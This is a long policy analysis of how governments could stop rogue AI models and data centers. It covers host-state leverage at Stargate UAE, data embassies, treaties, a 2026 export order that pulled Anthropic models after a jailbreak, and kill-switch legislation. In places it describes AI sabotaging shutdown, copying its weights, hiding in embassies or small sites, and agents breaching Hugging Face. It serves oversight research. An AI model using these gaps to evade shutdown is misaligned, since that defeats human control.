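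Over the next month, the US government could hurt G42 without acting in Abu Dhabi. BIS could probably end the chip approvals as quickly as it granted them, since the July rule took effect four days before its publication and without a public comment period. G42 also has property in the United States that sanctions could freeze. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that Core42 is expanding a data center in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Sanctions could also freeze the stakes that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, owns in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The UAE could respond by withholding some of the $1.4 trillion it has pledged to invest in the United States, or by restricting the use of the air base next to the campus.

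If the campus received no new chips for a year, 95% of its servers would still work at the failure rate assumed for Abilene. But the campus would fall behind newer sites, and replacing its chips would be hard. EnterpriseAM notes that no competitor yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. The remaining option would be Chinese chips, and using them would end the UAE's deal with the United States.

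The reverse case is simpler. If the Emirati government wanted the model stopped and the US government did not, its power companies could cut off the site the same day. American officials could protest, and later withhold chips, but they couldn't turn the machines back on. OpenAI would move its customers to data centers elsewhere, so the shutdown would protect the UAE from what the model did within the country but leave copies in Texas running.

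The campus needs both Emirati power and American software to run, so either government can stop the computers by withholding its part much more easily than the other can keep them on. This makes the joint arrangement safer against a rogue AI than a campus under one government, provided at least one of the two recognizes the danger. The exception is if the UAE takes control of the machines before the United States acts.

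### Does hosting give the UAE leverage?

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the risks to the United States of building these sites abroad. Host governments can lawfully compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. If American AI companies come to depend on foreign sites, the hosts could use that dependence as leverage in an unrelated dispute, and moving elsewhere would be slow and expensive. The paper compares this, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. It also raises concerns about theft of model weights and about attacks that no agreement with the host can prevent.

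The UAE's leverage depends on how much of the plan it completes. The first block of Stargate UAE would add 1% to the 20.4 gigawatts of large AI data centers on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI could manage without it. The full gigawatt would add about 5%, and five gigawatts would add about a quarter, although the world total will have grown before the campus reaches that size. Any American government would find it hard to ignore a threat to shut a site that large.

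The usual reply is that the host depends on the United States even more. The chips and much of the software that runs on them are American. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, describes the UAE's position as a standing status, while Saudi Arabia holds a license that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf. A host that seized the campus couldn't replace the chips and, if OpenAI acted in time, would have no OpenAI model to run on them.

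Both sides are right about different periods. In a sudden crisis the host has the advantage, because it can close the site in an afternoon and American countermeasures take months to hurt. Over several years the advantage passes to the country that makes the next generation of chips. The first period matters most for using the campus as a check on AI systems, because a rogue AI would act before export controls took effect.

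American leverage also depends on officials' willingness to use it. EnterpriseAM reports that an Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. Even if it did not, a president whose family does business with the host state would have a private reason to hesitate before cutting off its chip supply.

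### Data embassies

A host state can also agree to give up some of its power over a data center. A data embassy is a set of servers in one country that holds another country's data under the second country's laws. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center so that its records would survive an invasion or a cyberattack at home. Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval.

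The idea appeals to Gulf states for the same reason, but according to EnterpriseAM none of them has a data embassy yet. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, says a country would be asking its host to accept sensitive work on its territory that "you can't see", and to accept that "ultimately it's not yours".

Saudi Arabia has considered offering this to others on a much larger scale. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which the communications regulator published for comment in April 2025, describes three arrangements. In a private hub, a foreign government runs its own data center in Saudi Arabia with immunities set by treaty. In an extended hub, a company runs the site under a foreign country's law. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia serves private customers, whose content falls under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government has approved. Saudi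 authorities would help enforce that country's court orders.

These arrangements take away the host's more precise powers but still let it cut off a whole data center, along with every customer in it. If a rogue AI were running in a virtual hub under French law, a Saudi court might be unable to order the provider to search for it or hand over its files. The Saudi government's best option would be to ask a French court for an order, which would work only if the French authorities believed the warning and acted quickly.

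A small data embassy could shelter a dangerous model too. A trillion-parameter model needs two AI servers, which would fit in a server room inside an ordinary embassy. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars the host's police from entering an embassy without the ambassador's consent, even in an emergency, but the 1963 convention on consulates lets the host's officials assume consent when a fire or other disaster needs prompt action.

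Data embassy agreements could adopt the rule for consulates, which lets the host assume consent to enter in a fire or other disaster, and name a rogue AI as one such disaster. The guest country would reasonably fear that the host might invent an emergency to read its files. The agreement could therefore let the host's officers cut the network and power but not open or remove the disks. That would stop the AI and leave the guest's records encrypted and in place.

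### Investment treaties

Investment treaties can make a state compensate a foreign investor for closing its data center, but they don't prevent the closure. In such a treaty, two countries agree to protect each other's investors. If the host seizes an investor's property without compensation, the investor can bring a claim before an international tribunal without going through the host's courts. The tribunal normally awards what the property was worth just before the seizure.

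The United States and the UAE have no bilateral investment treaty, which weakens the position of the American companies at Stargate UAE. SoftBank might be better protected because Japan has such a treaty with the UAE, but only if SoftBank owns something there that the treaty covers. G42 could not normally use a treaty against its own government. An American company could try to hold its share through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the UAE, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable, because tribunals reject claims from companies that restructure later. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia on that ground. The American companies' contracts may also provide for arbitration.

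At $30 billion per gigawatt, the first 200-megawatt block would cost about $6 billion. If that value falls evenly to zero over five years, a closure would cost the owners about $100 million a month. A tribunal would probably not treat a closure of a few weeks as a seizure, since it would look for a lasting loss of most of the investment's value. But investors can also claim for unfair treatment, which is easier to prove.

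An investor's claim usually takes years, so it can't keep a data center running on the day of an emergency, but it matters beforehand, when a finance ministry asks what a shutdown might cost. Governments that have promised an investor stable rules face the greatest risk, because tribunals give weight to specific promises. A host that wants to keep its freedom to act should write an exception for dangerous AI systems into the contract before construction starts.

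### What a state can argue when it acts for public safety

A host's main defense is the police powers doctrine, which holds that ordinary regulation for public safety is not a seizure, even when it costs a foreign company a lot of money. Philip Morris also sued Uruguay, over rules that required health warnings to cover 80% of cigarette packs and limited each brand to one version. In 2016 the tribunal rejected the whole claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs. It accepted that Uruguay could rely on international health evidence without doing its own studies. The same reasoning would help a country that has no AI laboratory and relies on foreign evaluators to tell it that a model is dangerous.

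The defense fails when the safety reasons look like a pretext. In 1998 Mexico refused to renew a Spanish company's permit for a hazardous waste landfill after local protests. The tribunal in that case, Tecmed, found in 2003 that the site posed no serious danger, that politics explained the refusal, and that the burden on the company was out of proportion to any benefit. It awarded the company $5.5 million plus interest.

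A state can also plead necessity, which excuses it from an obligation when breaking it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The state must not have contributed to the danger. Tribunals disagreed when Argentina pleaded necessity over its 2001 economic collapse. The CMS tribunal rejected the plea and awarded the investor about $133 million, while the LG&E tribunal excused Argentina for about 17 months. A host that had invited the AI system in and ignored early warnings might lose because it had contributed to the danger. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may owe compensation for the investor's losses.

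These cases suggest that if the Emirati government wants to stop a rogue AI at Stargate UAE without having to pay for the campus, it should first ask OpenAI to withdraw the model, and cut the network and power only if that fails or would take too long. It should also record the evidence it had at the time, apply the same rule to G42's own models, and let the companies restart their other work after an inspection. Confiscating the chips would be much harder to defend, since the government doesn't need to own them to stop the model.

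## The US order that withdrew two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take its two most capable models offline in a single evening, without anyone cutting a cable or entering a data center. American law had no dedicated procedure for stopping an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

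### Three days from release to withdrawal

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

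Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration about it the day before the order. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are in Washington time.

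| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials tell Anthropic by phone to take them down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposes export controls |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
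| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports differing accounts of the hours before the letter. An Anthropic source said the government gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying without success to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter and described it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which The Straits Times published. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.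 Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it the same night. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that, by this standard, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

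Anthropic later tested older models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that outside cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter. The article also quotes a US official saying the government had run its own tests.

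The government has not published those tests. Soon after the order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything public about it was secondhand. He also mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If that was the real reason for the order, the argument over the jailbreak did not address it. On the public evidence, though, this jailbreak gave attackers very little they didn't already have.

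The models came back after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The administration gained lasting concessions from a three-week dispute, which gives officials a reason to use the same method again.

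### Why it worked in one evening

Customers have no copies of Anthropic's models and use them by sending requests over the internet to machines that run them, so the company could end access for everyone by changing its own software. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that evening that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 the script received an error message suggesting Opus 4.8 instead.

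The order took four hours and 38 minutes to work, while the Dutch case against the hosting company Zservers took more than a year. The Commerce Department did not need a judge, a public consultation, or knowledge of which buildings the models ran in. Customers in every country lost access without any host state taking part. The order was also precise. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the order did not cut off other organizations, such as hospitals, whose data might have been in the same buildings as Fable 5.

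All of this depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company had a great deal to lose by refusing. It had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and criminal violations of the export control act carry up to 20 years in prison.

The order restricted who could use the models, but its published terms did not require Anthropic to stop running them. American employees could lawfully have kept using both. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide only because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. If it learns to check nationality, the same order would cut off foreign customers and leave the models working for Americans.

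### What the order did not test

Anthropic could have refused. Officials would then have had to ask a court to enforce the letter, and Fable 5 could have stayed online during the case. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, argues that Anthropic could not practically challenge the order but would plausibly have won if it had. Both claims are reasonable. The export control act exempts most Commerce decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a company has few ways to sue, but the legal basis looks weak for an order this broad.

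Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* lists the two grounds in the letter. The 2018 export control act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how that risk covers an ordinary user in Toronto or a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff. Commerce also had to treat access to a model as an export, which it had not done before.

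Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains why export controls fit AI models badly. They regulate things that cross a border, but a model's weights can stay in the United States while people abroad use it through the cloud. The poor fit matters even more with a rogue AI, because a copy that ran on a stolen account in Ohio and attacked American hospitals would export nothing unless it sent its weights or other controlled technology abroad.

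Commerce also sent the letter to a company that could carry it out. If a model's weights had leaked and somebody else was running them, Anthropic could have complied fully without stopping that use. Commerce could write to cloud providers instead, but it would need to know which ones were hosting the model. Nobody reported that Fable 5 tried to keep its users, copy itself or interfere with the engineers who withdrew it, so the episode doesn't show how quickly a company could withdraw a model that resisted.

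### Perez's survey of powers to stop AI

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses the June order to argue that the law has hardly begun to deal with stopping AI systems. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, treats a stop as something an institution does, for which a switch is only one requirement. He asks four things about any stop:

- What can somebody interrupt?
- Who has the authority to do it?
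- What evidence justifies it?
- Whose knowledge counts in the decision?

These questions have simple answers for an escalator, since anyone who sees a person in danger may press the red button. Even so, a man caught in a station escalator near Boston in February 2026 lay there for more than twenty minutes while passengers walked by, and he later died. A chemical plant is harder to stop because operators have to shut it down in a particular order, and a railway is harder still because halting one train affects others. Perez considers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, the hardest to stop. Several companies each control part of such a system, stopping it in one place may leave it running in another, and it may work around attempts to stop it.

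Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None of them fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may start again. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez objects that such rules seldom specify who may press the button or who is responsible if nobody does.

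The study also examines some 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories separately read the material and sorted every case into categories. Perez fixed the sorting rules in advance so that he could not adjust them afterwards to get a stronger result. He kept 1,213 incidents. In about 80% of them (roughly 970), the analysis found that nobody had stopped the system.

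Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the coding also recorded what was missing. This was mostly legal authority or an institution to use it in cases of harm to information, money or society, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents.

The 80% figure needs careful handling, for several reasons:

- An AI system that an engineer switches off before it hurts anyone rarely becomes an incident, so the sample leaves out many of the stops that worked best.
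- Accounts of an incident often describe the harm and not how it ended. A company may have withdrawn a faulty product quietly.
- Some harms leave little to stop. Once a chatbot has given a user bad legal advice, switching it off doesn't help that user.
- Two language models can agree and both be wrong, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Deciding whether somebody could have stopped a system is also a judgment about something that never happened, which is hard even for an engineer who knows the system.

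Missing reports alone probably don't explain the result. If a quarter of the 970 cases had ended in a stop that nobody wrote about, the share without a stop would still be 60%. But the figure describes ordinary AI harms, so it doesn't measure the chance that a government would fail to stop a rogue AI.

The finding about AI agents is more relevant to data centers. If people mostly lack the technical means to stop an agent, a new law letting an official order it stopped would not help much by itself. Cutting power to the data center would be a crude substitute for those means. Perez recommends emergency authority to order interruption at what he calls the infrastructure layer, and a duty to keep a working means of stopping an AI agent at each site where that is possible. He also wants backups that don't depend on AI, in case a stop fails.

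### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower proposal in Congress on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down.

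The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would empower the secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to issue an order to a company. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company's system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year from selling others access to that system.

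Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or obtaining its own weights without permission. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts. The secretary could then order the company to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the weights and records and confirm that it had obeyed, and officials could inspect its sites to verify this.

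The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. An appeal would not suspend the order, so the model would stay off in the meantime and the company would gain nothing by delay.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would have neither its own switch nor direct access to developers' servers. The bill has some surprising gaps in particular situations.

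| Situation | Could the secretary issue an order? |
|---|---|
| An established commercial model sabotages a shutdown command | Yes, to the company that runs it |
| Fable 5 in June 2026 | Probably not, because a disputed jailbreak isn't a covered incident and the model had earned nothing in 2025 |
| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach | Doubtful, because the breach began in a test |
| Stolen weights on a criminal's servers | Perhaps to the developer, who couldn't carry it out |
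| A data center that only rents out space and power | No |

The revenue test is the oddest because, read literally, it would exempt each new model until the January after it had earned $500 million. The newest models are the most likely to behave in ways nobody has seen. The secretary could fix this by rule, since the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions, or by treating a whole family of models as one system.

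Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the problem that the bill excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so government lawyers could argue that an agent that has reached the open internet is no longer in one. A court might not accept that argument, and it would be simpler for the bill to cover any AI system that escapes from a test.

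The deadlines are also long compared with how fast a rogue AI could act. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, whereas copying the weights out takes minutes. After an order from the secretary, the company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. Disobeying could bring a fine of $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its model would take in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the fine. The attorney general could also sue, and a judge's order backed by the threat of jail would worry executives more than the fine.

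The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position in the new Congress, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November and, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, the party will control both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for kill switches in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

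### Could existing powers reach a data center?

Without the bill, a president who wanted to shut down the machines themselves would have to apply a law beyond the purpose Congress wrote it for. Grid operators' emergency powers, such as those in Texas, are meant for power shortages.

| Power | Who would have to obey | Could it stop machines in a data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | The company that receives it | Only if that company withdraws the model |
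| Defense Production Act | Companies that own or supply computing | Perhaps, by claiming the servers for defense work |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Companies that deal with a foreign customer | Perhaps, if a foreigner has an interest in the machines |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Telecom carriers | It could cut the site's connections in a war or threat of war |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply models | Not directly |

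The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defense contracts first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A president could try to use it to claim the servers running a dangerous model, which would push the model off them. The claim would reach the owner of the hardware, such as Oracle at Abilene, even if the developer refused to cooperate. But Congress meant the law to get things produced, and a judge might doubt that it covers taking machines to leave them idle. Most of the law's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

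The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the government used against the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, has a further weakness here because it does not let the president restrict the exchange of "information or informational materials" with foreigners. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are information too, though the argument would be weaker if the order covered server rental rather than the model's output.

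Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to giving the president power over the site itself. After proclaiming a war or the threat of one, the president can close facilities for wire communication, which would cut a data center campus off from the outside world. An attack by a foreign state's AI system might qualify as war or a threat of war, but a program that accidentally escaped from an American company probably would not, however much damage it did.

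Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company like Anthropic, the result would resemble the June withdrawal, limited to Europe. But a recall concerns who may supply the model in the EU, so it probably would not cover a data center in Frankfurt that ran the model only for customers in Brazil. The Commission also has no officers to send into a data center. Germany has police it could send, but they would act under German law.

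None of these powers lets an official issue an order that takes effect the same day, as Lutnick could with the June letter, and also reaches the owner of the machines when the developer can't or won't comply. Lieu's bill could do so with a modest change that let the secretary send the same order to the cloud provider or data center operator once the developer had failed to act. An official could then send orders to OpenAI, then Oracle, then Crusoe within hours, and each could shut off more than the one before.

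## China's bitcoin-mining ban and the will to act against AI

A government with the legal power to shut down data centers must still be willing to use that power. In 2021 China shut down most of its bitcoin mining, a large computing industry, within a few months. Its officials relied on administrative notices and state-owned power companies, and the closures had little effect on the wider economy. Any government would lose far more by closing AI data centers.

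### How China closed its mines

Bitcoin-mining computers compete to guess a number that completes the next block of transactions, and the owner of the first machine to find one receives new bitcoins. A machine's hashrate is the number of guesses it makes each second, so a country's share of the world's hashrate shows how much of the mining happens there. Mining machines can't be used for anything else. Each draws about three kilowatts and needs only a slow internet connection.

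China had more than three-quarters of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019, according to The Ghana Report's *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect*. Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share was already falling sharply before the government acted. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, where Rauchs worked, maps where miners operate and put China's share at 46% in April 2021 and 34.3% in June.

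The crackdown began in May 2021, when a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to act against mining. The provinces chose their own methods. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy-saving targets, opened a hotline where residents could report mines. On June 18 Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 listed sites within two days. The state owns the grid companies, so officials could cut off the mines without a court order or the miners' cooperation. Industrial mines are also easy to spot in a utility's records, because they draw the same heavy load day and night.

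Beijing also told banks in June to stop handling bitcoin transactions, and later declared all such transactions illegal. A miner who kept operating would then have had trouble selling the coins inside China.

In September the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, joined the central bank and nine other authorities in issuing a notice on mining. It banned new projects and made the ban one of the criteria for judging how well local governments save energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). This gave local officials a personal reason to enforce a policy that many had cause to dislike, since mines paid rent and bought electricity that remote districts might not otherwise sell. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former senior official in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and for abuses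 of power that included helping a mining company.

China Daily reported that by November the NDRC was focusing on industrial mines and on state-owned bodies that mined, and was considering punitive electricity prices for people who mined on cheap household rates.

### Where the machines went

| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
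| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

The American share of bitcoin mining more than doubled in four months, but much of that increase came from China's exit shrinking the total. Removing China's 46% would have raised the American share to 31% even if no machines had moved.

Total bitcoin mining fell by 38% after the crackdown and recovered by 20% over July and August, which left it at 0.62 × 1.2, or about 74% of its earlier level. Allowing for this drop, American mining grew by a little over half between April and August, and Kazakhstan's by nearly two-thirds. The Cambridge researchers took the recovery as a sign that owners had moved some Chinese equipment abroad. Miners could move their machines quickly because each one fits in a suitcase and works wherever there is cheap power.

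Kazakhstan soon had trouble supplying electricity to its new bitcoin miners. In January 2022, during a power shortage, the national grid operator cut miners off, so some owners who had left China the previous summer lost their electricity for the second time within a year.

### The mining that came back

China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was zero in July and August 2021 and 22.3% in September, according to CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). Miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge map relies on the internet addresses from which miners connect to mining pools, groups that combine their computing power and share the rewards. A miner who connects through a server in another country appears on the map there. Chinese miners appear to have hidden behind such servers until they thought it was safe to stop, as the South China Morning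 Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reported. The zero was therefore probably wrong, and the map may have counted some Chinese machines in other countries that August.

Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that China had 21.11% of global bitcoin mining in January 2022, second only to the United States. Hashrate Index, an industry tracker, estimated that it still had about 14% in October 2025. Both figures are uncertain because miners in China have good reason to hide, but both indicate that a substantial industry survived the ban.

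Bitcoin mining worldwide drew roughly ten gigawatts in early 2022, so a fifth of it would have needed about two gigawatts, more than the computers at Colossus 2 use. China owns its grid companies and had threatened officials over mining, yet it either failed to find that much load or let it run. The mining probably survived because it was spread over many small sites.

China's hidden bitcoin mines are relevant to whether a few copies of a rogue AI might survive the closure of its main sites. A hidden mine with 300 machines draws about a megawatt, enough to run roughly a hundred eight-chip AI servers, which could host 50 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Few hidden mines could switch to AI, because a hundred such servers would cost about $25 million. But China's experience suggests that a state may struggle to find small AI sites through their electricity use. China closed its big mines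 in weeks, but after more than four years of enforcement it apparently still had many small ones.

### Why closing AI would cost more

China's stated reasons were that mining used a lot of energy, emitted a lot of carbon and contributed little to the economy, according to the China Justice Observer's summary of the notice. The economic reason was fair, and no Chinese ministry needed the mines to do its work. Miners worldwide earned about $15 billion in 2021, from about 900 new coins a day at an average price of around $47,000. A 34.3% share of that is about $5 billion.

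AI is already a much larger business than bitcoin mining was. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. Not all of that is for AI, and investment is not revenue, but the total is nearly 50 times what the world's bitcoin miners earned in 2021. Construction firms, power companies, chipmakers and pension funds would lose money if governments began closing data centers.

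Governments have also become customers of AI companies. The US Defense Department uses a version of xAI's Grok model for intelligence and to choose targets, and the military used it in its operations in Iran, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. An official who considered closing the data center behind such a model would face objections from the military as well as from shareholders.

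Rivalry with China gives American leaders another reason not to act against their own data centers. President Trump has warned states against regulating AI, saying it would cede ground to China, The News Minute reported in *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. He was not facing an emergency when he made these statements, and a president can change his mind overnight, but officials below him can still infer that a proposal to shut something down will need very strong evidence.

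The same rivalry makes the US government more willing to disrupt AI computing in other countries. After a November US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, Nvidia reportedly told server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with a deal to supply TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, was losing its financing as banks withdrew about $500 million of credit. The US government accepted much damage to AI businesses in the region, and most of it fell on people who don't vote in American elections.

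### New York's pause

Public opposition to data centers pushes governments to restrict them. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building one in their community. This opposition can change a politician's position quickly. In May, New York Governor Kathy Hochul said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium", but on July 14 she signed the first statewide one and then made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

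New York's order stops new environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes standards. It also covers expansions but leaves the state's 148 existing data centers alone (Reason, *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers*, 2026). Applications the state had already deemed complete are exempt (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026).

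New York gave up relatively little, because the largest hyperscale developers had mostly built elsewhere. Even so, Hochul chose a milder measure than the legislature's bill, which applies to data centers starting at 20 megawatts. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto that bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) described residents and environmental groups still pressing her to sign it on December 2. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, prefers the governor's version.

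Meanwhile, the state is building its own AI computing capacity. Hochul launched Empire AI, a research program with a supercomputer at the University at Buffalo, when she was a stronger supporter of AI, according to WAMC (*WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, 2026). In November, her office announced that construction had begun on the program's new center, under an initiative worth more than $500 million (Monterose, *New York AI Supercomputing Project Starts Construction*, 2026).

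The polls suggest that public opposition to data centers would be of limited help in an AI emergency. New Yorkers backed the moratorium by two to one in August, but only 2% of likely voters called data centers their most important issue in the governor's race, compared with 22% for the economy. Their complaints are mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. Voters who oppose a local data center for those reasons may not want the government to shut down the AI services they use at work.

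### The Texas audit

Texas has far more at stake. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid. The queue had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centers made up about 90% of it, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. No further project could move ahead until the audit was complete. The directive covered data centers of every size and type, though it might not apply to sites outside ERCOT's territory or to those that generated all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

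Abbott closed part of that gap on September 21 by telling the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, to hold its permits as well. The hold was hard to enforce. In October two campaign groups noticed that some data center construction permits were still going through, and TCEQ had to shut down its automated filing system and ask for paper applications.

TCEQ resumed environmental permits for data centers in November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on the effects on local communities. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reported that nobody had yet published the results. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, its base in southern Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Abbott had lost the November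 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to stop approvals until legislators pass stricter laws.

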